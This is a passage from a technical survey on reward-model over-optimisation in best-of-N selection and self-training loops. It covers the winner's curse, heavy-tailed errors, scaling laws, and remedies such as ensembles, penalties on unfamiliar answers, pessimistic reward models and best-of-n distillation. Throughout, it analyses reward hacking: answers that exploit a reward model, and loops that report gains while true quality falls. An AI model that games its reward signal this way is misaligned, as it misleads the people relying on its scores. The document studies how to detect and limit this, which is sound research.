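The ratio can also get worse, because a model's answers might come to differ little in true quality while it can still make them longer. If the standard deviation of true reward falls to 0.5 while that of length stays at 1, selection adds two standard deviations of length for every point of true reward, up from half a standard deviation. This again holds for every selection rule.

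Correcting the score works better than loosening the selection rule, but the developer has to know about the bias. Subtracting $0.5\,\ell$ from each score stops length from rising and slightly increases the true gain from top-1 of 8, from 1.01 to 1.08. Top-2 selection on the uncorrected score gains 0.80 and still adds length.

Each round of selection also reduces the variance in true reward available to the next round. Breeders call this the Bulmer effect, and *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance* (Dekkers) gives formulas for it. In the plain model with a reliability of 0.5, the true rewards of the top-1 answers have only 69% of the original variance. If the fine-tuned model keeps that narrower spread and the reward model's errors stay as large as before, reliability falls from 0.50 to about 0.41, and a second round gains roughly 0.75 instead of 1.01. Keeping the top two answers also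 leaves 69% of the variance, and keeping the top four leaves 74%.

### A test on models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang tested the normal model in a related setting, loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model gets the current instruction and four of its recent mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a small set of test questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction.

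Hu and Tang select instructions by test score, whereas self-training selects answers by reward-model score and then changes the model's weights. The errors in the test scores come from using a small set of questions and shrink as the set grows, but running a reward model again doesn't shrink its errors. Hu and Tang call reward-model over-optimisation "the corresponding phenomenon", but their results carry over to self-training only by analogy.

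They split the error in each candidate's measured gain into two parts. One part is specific to the candidate. The other is shared by the whole round, because the loop compares all the candidates with the same current instruction on the same questions. They prove three propositions:

1. The best-scored candidate's measured advantage over the round's average is $\sigma\kappa$, and its true advantage is $h^2\sigma\kappa$, with both the spread σ and the reliability $h^2$ calculated within the round. The shared error cancels when candidates compete with one another, so it doesn't affect which one wins. It does affect the reported gain over the current instruction, though it averages zero on fresh questions.
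2. To maximise the expected gain in a single round, the loop should adopt the candidate with the highest expected true gain, and only if that gain is positive. If the errors are independent, this amounts to a cutoff on the measured gain. The cutoff is $-\mu\,\sigma_e^2/\sigma_r^2$, where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite.
3. If the candidates are all equally harmful, a loop that adopts anything with a positive measured gain gets steadily worse while reporting progress at every step. Adding candidates makes this happen more often.

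The cutoff for a measured gain in the second proposition can be high. In a pilot run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. If the error in a measured gain is 8 points, which is plausible for 16 questions, the cutoff is about 12 points. If the error is 2 points, the cutoff is below 1 point.

The third proposition has no counterpart in the basic self-training loop as long as errors are normal and independent. Every candidate answer in the basic loop comes from the current model, so even an uninformative reward model would select answers of average quality, and the average would stay the same. Quality can fall in Hu and Tang's loop because the rewrites are, on average, worse than the instruction they replace.

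They ran the loops with Qwen models on three tasks: classifying questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). They estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out questions per task.

To check the first proposition, they divided the held-out questions into a small selection set and a remainder, picked the rewrite that scored best on the selection set in each round, and measured its advantage on both. The normal formula predicted the ratio of the advantage on the remainder to the advantage on the selection set with an average error of 0.064, across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. Using the actual distribution of true effects reduced the error to 0.034. The normal formula overestimated reliability where the effects had heavy tails. Both predictions used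 inputs from the same data they were checked against, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than it tests how well the formula forecasts new data.

With 16 questions, the winner's held-out advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Reliability falls when candidates barely differ. On Banking77, the true effects of the 7-billion-parameter model's rewrites had a spread of only 0.6 points, compared with 7 to 8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model across the three tasks. Reliability could also fall in best-of-N selection when a strong model's answers to a prompt are about equally good.

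A harder test used estimates from a separate pilot run to predict how much the first adopted rewrite would be overestimated. The average overestimate was 9.1 points with 16 questions, compared with a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 questions, compared with a predicted 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the overestimate was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, though this was based on only four adoptions.

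Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study in four settings, with eight runs each. At the end of the runs, the loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The loops reused the same questions in every round, and with 16 questions the inflation grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. A reward model's errors can build up in a similar way if the model stays fixed over several rounds of self-training.

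Asking more questions increased the real gains on TREC, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but not on the mathematics task. Neither alternative acceptance rule beat simply adopting the best-scored rewrite. A rule based on the second proposition ended 2.1 points behind, and one that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions ended 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. This fits the normal model, in which improving the scores helps more than refining the rule. None of the rules kept more than one candidate, so the study didn't test looser selection.

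Shrinking the reported gains according to the loop's own estimate of reliability removed most of the inflation on average. It still left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because it can't correct an error that all the candidates share. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions worked better and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. For self-training, the closest equivalent is to check progress with human raters or with a reward model that wasn't used for selection.

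### Assumptions that could favour looser selection if they fail

Under the normal model, the small-sample effect is the only reason to prefer top-2 to top-1. Any other case for looser selection depends on one of the model's assumptions being wrong.

Normality is the most obvious assumption to question. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, objects to the breeder's equation because it relies strongly on the parents' genetic values being normally distributed, which nobody can observe. The distribution of the true reward r can't be observed either. Without normality, a higher score may not even mean a better answer. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, give an example in which the true reward is −1 or +1 and the error is −10 or +10, each equally likely. An answer that scores 9 must then have a true reward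 of −1, while one that scores −9 must have a true reward of +1. Heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are more common than a normal distribution allows, can cause the same problem among the highest scores.

The model also assumes that every answer's error has the same typical size. Suppose a familiar kind of answer scores 2.0 with an error of standard deviation 1, and an unusual one scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2. Their expected true rewards are 1.0 and 0.5, so top-1 selection keeps the worse answer in expectation. Top-2 keeps both, for an average of 0.75. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that choosing the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad when error sizes differ, because a few very noisy candidates can outscore many accurate ones. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each candidate's error size from its estimate can fail just as badly. Their rule takes the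 highest estimate from a randomly sized group of the least noisy candidates, and it requires only a ranking of the candidates by noise. Looser selection helps somewhat when error sizes differ, but excluding the unreliable scores helps more.

The error e may also depend on the true reward r. If a reward model overrates fluent but wrong answers, its errors are largest on bad answers, and r and e are negatively correlated. The slope of r on the score s becomes $(\sigma_r^2 + \mathrm{cov}(r,e))/\sigma_s^2$, which is negative if the covariance is below $-\sigma_r^2$. Selection then makes answers worse under every rule, and looser rules do less damage because they select less strongly.

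Finally, the model assumes that errors on different answers are unrelated. An error shared by all the answers to one prompt breaks this assumption, but it matters only when answers to different prompts are ranked together or held to the same cutoff.

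## When selecting harder makes answers worse

Under the normal noise model, stricter selection always raises true reward, though by less than it raises the score. In experiments with real reward models, however, the true reward of the winning answer often rises, levels off and then falls as N grows, while its score keeps climbing. A small set of bad answers that the reward model scores too highly is enough to cause this.

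### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a prompt exploit the reward model, for example by presenting a wrong solution in a style that raters usually liked. Every exploit outscores every honest answer. The reward model scores honest answers correctly, and their true rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

Top-1 selection keeps an exploit whenever the N candidates include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. Otherwise it keeps the answer with the highest true reward. The table's last two columns give the average true reward of the kept answer when an exploit is worth as much as an average answer and when it is two standard deviations worse.

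| Candidates N | Exploit wins | True reward, exploits worth 0 | True reward, exploits worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 72% | 0.72 | −0.73 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 | −1.63 |

The best honest answer improves slowly, from 1.42 with 8 candidates to 2.83 with 256. The chance of drawing an exploit grows almost in proportion to N at first, so the harm from exploits eventually outweighs this improvement. True reward peaks at about 22 candidates if exploits are average and at about 13 if they are bad, but the winner's average score keeps rising throughout the table.

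Keeping more answers helps here. About 16% of the answers kept by top-4 of 64 are exploits, compared with 47% for top-1 of 64, and the average true reward rises from 1.23 to about 1.6 if exploits are worth 0. But top-1 of 16 does nearly as well, with 15% exploits and a true reward of 1.50. A selection rule can multiply an answer's frequency by at most one divided by the fraction of candidates it keeps. Top-4 of 64 and top-1 of 16 both keep one in sixteen, so neither can raise the exploit rate above 16%. Top-1 of 16 needs a quarter as many samples per prompt, while top-4 of 64 produces four training answers per prompt instead of one.

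Top-k and top-1 selection give different results when exploits become common within a batch. Top-4 of 256 and top-1 of 64 both keep one candidate in 64, but the first ends up with 59% exploits and the second with 47%. A batch of 256 candidates often contains several exploits, which can take several of the four places.

Repeated rounds of self-training compound the problem. If the model learned to reproduce its top-1-of-8 answers exactly, its exploit rate would rise from 1% to 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round of top-1-of-64. Real fine-tuning copies the selected answers less exactly, but a developer who chooses a small N for each round can still select very hard over the whole run.

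### The measured best-of-n curve

Most later work on over-optimisation builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao et al. treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true rewards. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. The smaller models then selected answers, which the gold model scored.

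For best-of-n sampling they found that the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of top-1's selections from the model's own output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain starts at zero, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it at N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. It predicted the results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already seen.

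Near the peak, even a large error in N loses little of the gain, because KL grows with the logarithm of N. Suppose the gain peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. Top-1 of 8 gets 80% of the peak gain, top-1 of 16 gets 90%, and top-1 of 1,000 gets 95%. If the reward model is worse and the peak comes earlier, the same 1,000 candidates could be well past the point where the gain returns to zero.

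Larger reward models did better. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β shrank as the reward model grew, so its curve bent downwards later. More comparison data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gain from selection was smaller, but the peak stayed at almost the same KL.

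Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the downturn. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to such errors, and β mostly to selection reaching answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score by reducing this second problem, but doesn't reduce the errors captured by α.

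"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the KL at which best-of-n peaks isn't a safe limit or a useful target for other methods. When gold score was plotted against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so a small reward model that shares the gold model's mistakes would look more accurate than it is. The study also used GPT-3 models from 2022, so its constants are of historical interest. The general shape has held up in other settings, including methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment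 Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods with GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results with half the error of a quadratic. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the downturn and may have made it worse. Subtracting a known bias may therefore lead the model to exploit another one.

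### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The exploits in the worked example are a special class of answers. True reward can also stop rising when the errors have no pattern, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and city sizes and fortunes are common examples of heavy tails.

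Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens to threshold selection as the cutoff rises. As in the normal model, the score is the true reward plus an independent error. They prove two results:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to the average of all answers. Extreme selection achieves nothing.
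- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the accepted answers grows without limit.

If a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent, heavy-tailed error that produces extreme values more often than the true reward does, an answer with an extremely high score almost certainly has a very large error and a true reward close to average. At moderate cutoffs the score still carries some information, so as the cutoff rises, the average true reward of the selected answers first rises and then falls back toward the average for all answers. It falls below that average only if errors are related to quality, for example when answers that exploit the reward model are worse than average.

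When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, there is a best degree of strictness for selection. A developer who has gone past it gets better answers, as well as less inflated scores, by loosening the rule or drawing fewer candidates.

A small KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is $1/t^2$, so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If a new model gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise answers as the old model did, its average score rises by about 2, but its divergence from the old model is only 0.006 nats. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 2 requires a divergence of at least 2 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some model reaches an arbitrarily high average at an arbitrarily small divergence.

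They then tested whether scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the chat model's text looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it for 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

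These results make heavy tails less likely for those two reward models, but they don't rule out exploits. In the 1% example, every exploit could score just above the best honest answers, and the distribution of scores would still have a light tail. Independence fails there because the error depends on the kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails depends on independence, which they acknowledge seems to fail in practice.

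### How much selection the comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't say precisely how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for it and tested it with newer models. They start from a simplified world with a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the model at most K nats from where it started. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in true reward can't exceed

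$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part is the usual square-root limit for normal rewards. The M part comes from the number of answers compared, which is at most 2M. The data contain no information about any other answers. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of m normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

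Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. Their method compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which uses up the M comparisons, and selects by the resulting ranking. The guaranteed gain has the same form, with $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\ln(1+2pM)$. The logarithm is about half as large, so the gain is smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt 2$. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit is 5.2σ and the formula for the achievable gain gives about 3.6σ. If the comparisons are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the same law holds once there are enough comparisons for the mistakes to average out.

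Aouad and colleagues followed the gold-model design: a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true reward, and smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters selected the answers. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of user conversations, drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained the smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to select from N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any N.

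With the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and error-free labels, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in M. The fits were similar for the larger reward models, and for exponential tilting in place of best-of-N. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, about a third of the labels changed, and the fits explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation.

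The data clearly rule out rapid growth with M, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from plain $\ln M$. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with noisy ones. The square root fitted significantly better only for the two larger reward models with clean labels. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and each fit uses ten points. The larger datasets also contained more prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

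The law implies that the KL budget should grow like $\ln(pM)$. The divergence of top-1 selection is close to $\ln N - 1$ for large N, so the best N grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root under the achievable version of the law. Doubling the data therefore supports at most about twice as many candidates. It also adds little reward, since going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the upper limit from 5.2σ to 5.3σ.

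Turning this into a limit on the number of candidates requires p, the overlap between the answers relevant to different prompts. Nobody has measured p, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylised quantity. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, a budget of $\ln(pM)$ allows about 8,000 candidates, while $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ allows about 20. With p = 0.1%, $\ln(pM)$ allows about 800. In the experiment, the best N came from the gold model's scores on the test prompts, which a developer wouldn't have.

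The theorem also doesn't show where answers start to get worse. It gives an upper bound on the gain, which stops rising once K exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer the data don't cover gets the average. Selecting harder on these scores never makes answers worse. But real reward models score unfamiliar answers unreliably, and some of those scores are far too high.

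A developer therefore still has to find the peak by having human raters or a better reward model score a sample of top-1 answers at several values of N. Because of the N-to-KL conversion, a few values such as 4, 16, 64 and 256 are enough to show the curve.

### Correcting the score

Loosening the selection rule only reduces reliance on the reward model's ranking, while a correction changes the ranking itself. In the 1% example, suppose that a penalty moves nine tenths of the exploits to the bottom and leaves the honest answers in order. Top-1 of 64 then selects an exploit for 6% of prompts instead of 47%. If exploits are worth 0, average true reward rises from 1.23 to about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for top-4 of 64 without the penalty. Such a penalty is difficult to design because it must identify exploits without access to true reward.

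**Ensembles.** An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained from different random starts or on different samples of the comparisons. Averaging the scores cancels errors that the models don't share. In the normal model with a reliability of 0.5, averaging four reward models with unrelated errors raises the reliability to 0.8 and the true gain of top-1 of 8 from 1.01 to 1.27. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the gain is only 1.12, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.16. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, since an exploit must then score highly on every model. But reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to overrate some of the same exploits, and neither method corrects errors that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, though according to the subtitle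 of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

**Penalties on unfamiliar answers.** Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of answers that differ from those the language model usually gives. They train a small network, on ordinary answers only, to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They then select answers by the score minus a multiple of this error. The penalty takes about as much computation as the score itself.

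The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter language model on problems with checkable answers and drew up to 512 candidates per problem. The small network was trained only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives accuracy in percent at the best number of candidates, N, and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
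| Score alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty raised the best accuracy by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues' figures show a drop of 1.5 points after the peak, although they describe performance as improving steadily with N. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it, with or without the penalty. A penalty limits the damage when a reward model is wrong about a whole kind of problem, but it can't make the model's scores informative.

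Some of the gain may come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved it to rank 996 and put a correct answer in the required format first. Favouring typical answers helps when they follow instructions that answers exploiting the reward model don't, but it also counts against excellent answers that are unusual.

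Self-training adds a complication that best-of-N sampling doesn't have. If developers retrain the small network on the new model's answers after each round, any exploit that got through becomes more familiar to the network and its penalty shrinks. Keeping the original network avoids this, but that network would then penalise every real change in the model's style. Yu and colleagues tested selection without fine-tuning.

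Another remedy limits the whole distribution of selected answers instead of penalising individual ones. Yu and colleagues report that this approach, used by Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, kept performance from falling as N grew but seldom beat ordinary best-of-N with the best choice of N. It is still useful to a developer who can't find the best N.

**Pessimistic reward models.** *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward model itself. The method starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly draws candidate answers, selects the best of n by the model's current scores, and trains the model to score those winners lower relative to reference answers. A second term in the training objective keeps the model in agreement with the human comparisons, so a high score remains only if the comparisons support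 it. The developer doesn't have to know in advance what the exploits look like, because they turn up among the selected answers.

On a summarisation task, best-of-n answers chosen by the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original reward model, but they still lost more often than they won. Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward model with no KL penalty. The resulting model wrote good summaries even though it had moved a long way from its starting point. Their theoretical guarantee compares the result only with policies whose answers the comparison data cover. If the weight on the comparison data is too low, the reward model lowers the scores of good answers as well as exploits.

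Soft best-of-N, which samples answers with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, loosens selection but doesn't correct the ranking, although writers on over-optimisation usually discuss it as an alternative to top-1. Aminian and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best possible answer. The bound for top-1 depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer, while the bound for soft best-of-N depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term that shrinks as λ grows. When the reward model is poor, an intermediate λ can therefore have a better guarantee than top-1, though its actual results may not be better.

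Aminian and colleagues compared top-1 with soft selection on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a 1-billion-parameter language model and another language model as judge. With a weak reward model, top-1 got worse at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. They also cite Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who proposed a hedging method to limit over-optimisation in both best-of-N and its soft version.

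In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to choose training data. They accept every candidate whose reward is at or above the average for its prompt and accept the others with a probability that falls exponentially with their distance below it. They wanted to stop an 8-billion-parameter shopping assistant from reasoning at length about easy requests. The reward was 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for long reasoning that grew with the model's success rate on the request. The full method cut output by up to about 80% without losing accuracy. Random acceptance wasn't enough by itself. In one variant, removing a stabilising term from the training objective reduced accuracy from 89% to 64%, and the model went back to reasoning about every request. Ge and colleagues could check correctness directly, so their experiment had no learned reward model to exploit.

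Soft selection works poorly against the exploits in the 1% example. If each exploit scores 4, above almost any honest answer, soft selection from 64 candidates with λ = 1 reduces exploits from 47% of selections to about 19%. But the honest answers it keeps are also much weaker, and average true reward is only about 0.8 if exploits are worth 0. Top-1 of 16 selects fewer exploits and reaches 1.50, although it moves the model further. Soft selection spreads its choices over mediocre honest answers while still giving each exploit the highest probability of any candidate. It does better when the top-scoring candidate is only slightly overrated and the candidates just behind it are nearly as good.

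## Training on the single best sample: best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n sampling needs n generations for every answer the user reads. Best-of-n distillation moves the extra computation into training. The developer fine-tunes the model until a single sample from it resembles the best of n samples from the old model, after which each answer needs only one generation.

How quickly distillation makes up for the compute used in training depends on traffic. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) drew 200 comparison answers to each of 5,000 prompts, about a million generations. A model that replaces best-of-8 saves seven generations per answer, so it makes up for that sampling after roughly 143,000 answers, not counting the compute for the fine-tuning itself.

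A disadvantage of distillation is that the resulting model is harder to update. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-N sampling needs only a new reward model, while a trained model needs retraining. Distillation also copies the reward model's errors into the language model's weights, and switching to a better reward model doesn't remove them.

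### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is self-training with top-1 selection, as in RAFT. For each prompt, the loss is −ln q(y), where y is the answer the reward model scores highest and q(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives it. With unlimited prompts, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the top-1 distribution exactly.

One winner per prompt gives the model very little information about the best-of-n distribution. Selecting from eight candidates changes an answer's log-probability by 1.20 nats on average, but a whole answer contains far more randomness. Dong and colleagues' starting model had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model) of about 3.8 on held-out replies, or 1.3 nats per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer contains around 130 nats, nearly all from accidents of wording that had nothing to do with winning.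 The loss raises the probability of these accidents along with everything else, and they average out only over many prompts. The loss also ignores the losing answers, which would help to show which features mattered.

Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n distillation with eight candidates barely improved on the starting model. Amini and colleagues found that it moved the model too far for the reward it gained. Dong and colleagues got better results by repeating it over many rounds of 2,048 prompts each. Their average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.14 with 8 candidates and to 2.29 with 32.

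Even so, the model never matched the best-of-32 answers it was first trained on. Those answers scored 3.43 on average, while single answers at the end of training averaged only 2.29. Part of this gap is the winner's curse, since the model can't learn the lucky errors in the winners' scores, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how much the model learns in each round.

One advantage of plain fine-tuning is that sampling and training are separate steps, so the best samples can come from a stronger model. Dong and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on its own best samples and raised its score from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it on the best samples of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.74.

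### Matching the whole top-1 distribution

Let p be the old model, q the model in training and $p_N$ the top-1 distribution. There are two KL divergences between q and $p_N$, and they punish different mistakes:

- $\mathrm{KL}(p_N \| q)$ averages over winners. It is large when q rarely gives answers that often win. Fine-tuning on winners minimises this one, and it tends to leave q spread too widely.
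- $\mathrm{KL}(q \| p_N)$ averages over q's own answers. It is large when q gives answers that rarely win. Minimising it can make q concentrate on a few safe answers.

Amini and colleagues minimise the second. If the old model rarely draws the same answer twice, substituting the top-1 density gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_N) = (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\ln u(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \ln N$$

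where u(y) is the share of the old model's answers that score below y. Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective with top-1's reshaped reward, ln u, and a penalty weight of 1/(N−1). Standard reinforcement learning software can therefore optimise it, and Amini and colleagues used PPO.

The exact value of u(y) is unknown, so it is estimated by drawing M answers from the old model and counting how many score lower than y. For all 5,000 prompts, the score distribution estimated from 250 draws was statistically indistinguishable from the one estimated from 600. Even 32 draws, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results at N = 10.

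Raising N in this method requires no extra sampling, because N is only a parameter in the formula. But the number of comparison answers limits how large an N is useful. At N = 512, half of all winners come from above the 99.86th percentile, and 200 comparison answers are too few to distinguish the 99.6th percentile from the 99.9th.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind, minimise a weighted sum of both divergences:

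$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, q) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_N)$$

Each training step then combines ordinary fine-tuning on a winner with a reinforcement learning update on one of the model's own answers. They tested this on news summaries with N = 8 and 16 comparison answers per prompt. Weighting the two terms equally made both divergences small, while using either term alone mainly reduced that term's own divergence. Using only the first term also left the model's answers at noticeably lower score quantiles.

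Sampling sixteen comparison answers per prompt takes a lot of compute for a large model, so the practical version, J-BOND, draws two. With two draws, the estimate of u can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and ln 0 is minus infinity. J-BOND therefore replaces ln u with a cruder reward, which is −ln 16 if the answer scores below both comparison answers and 0 otherwise. The constant makes the average reward equal ln u for a median answer, which scores below both a quarter of the time, because −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5. The approximation is also close at the 10th percentile, where the average reward is −2.25 and ln u is −2.30. At the 90th percentile the average reward is −0.03 and ln u is −0.11, so J-BOND barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones.

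### Learning from the losers as well

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, uses the worst of the n candidates as well as the best. They show that, in the best-of-n distribution, the log-probability gap between the best and worst candidates is wider than in the old model by an average of

$$c_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8, $c_n$ is 18.1 nats. The pair loss is the squared difference between $c_n$ and the amount by which the model in training has so far widened the log-probability gap between the two answers. Each answer's probability under the old model cancels out, so chance differences in wording, which dominate plain fine-tuning, matter much less.

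The best-of-n distribution only approximately minimises this loss, though Gui and colleagues say that it is the minimiser. The widening varies from pair to pair in the best-of-n distribution, while the loss has the same target for every pair. For n = 2, setting the derivative to zero gives a model that multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{2u}$, whereas exact best-of-2 uses a factor proportional to u. This model beats the old one 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for exact best-of-2, so the error makes little difference there.

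A bigger problem is that the model can reduce the pair loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the plain loss on the winner, which keeps the winner's probability up, and weights the two losses so that they contribute about equally.

### Why only the rank of a score matters

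Like top-1 selection, all of these methods use scores only to rank answers, so doubling or cubing every score would change nothing.

Top-1 selection protects training against extreme scores. Suppose a glitch gives one strange answer a score of 50, while normal answers score between −1 and 1. If we use reinforcement learning on the raw score with a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal model gives the strange answer almost every time, even if the old model gave it only once in $10^{17}$ attempts. Training on the top-1 of 8 samples can make the answer at most eight times as common.

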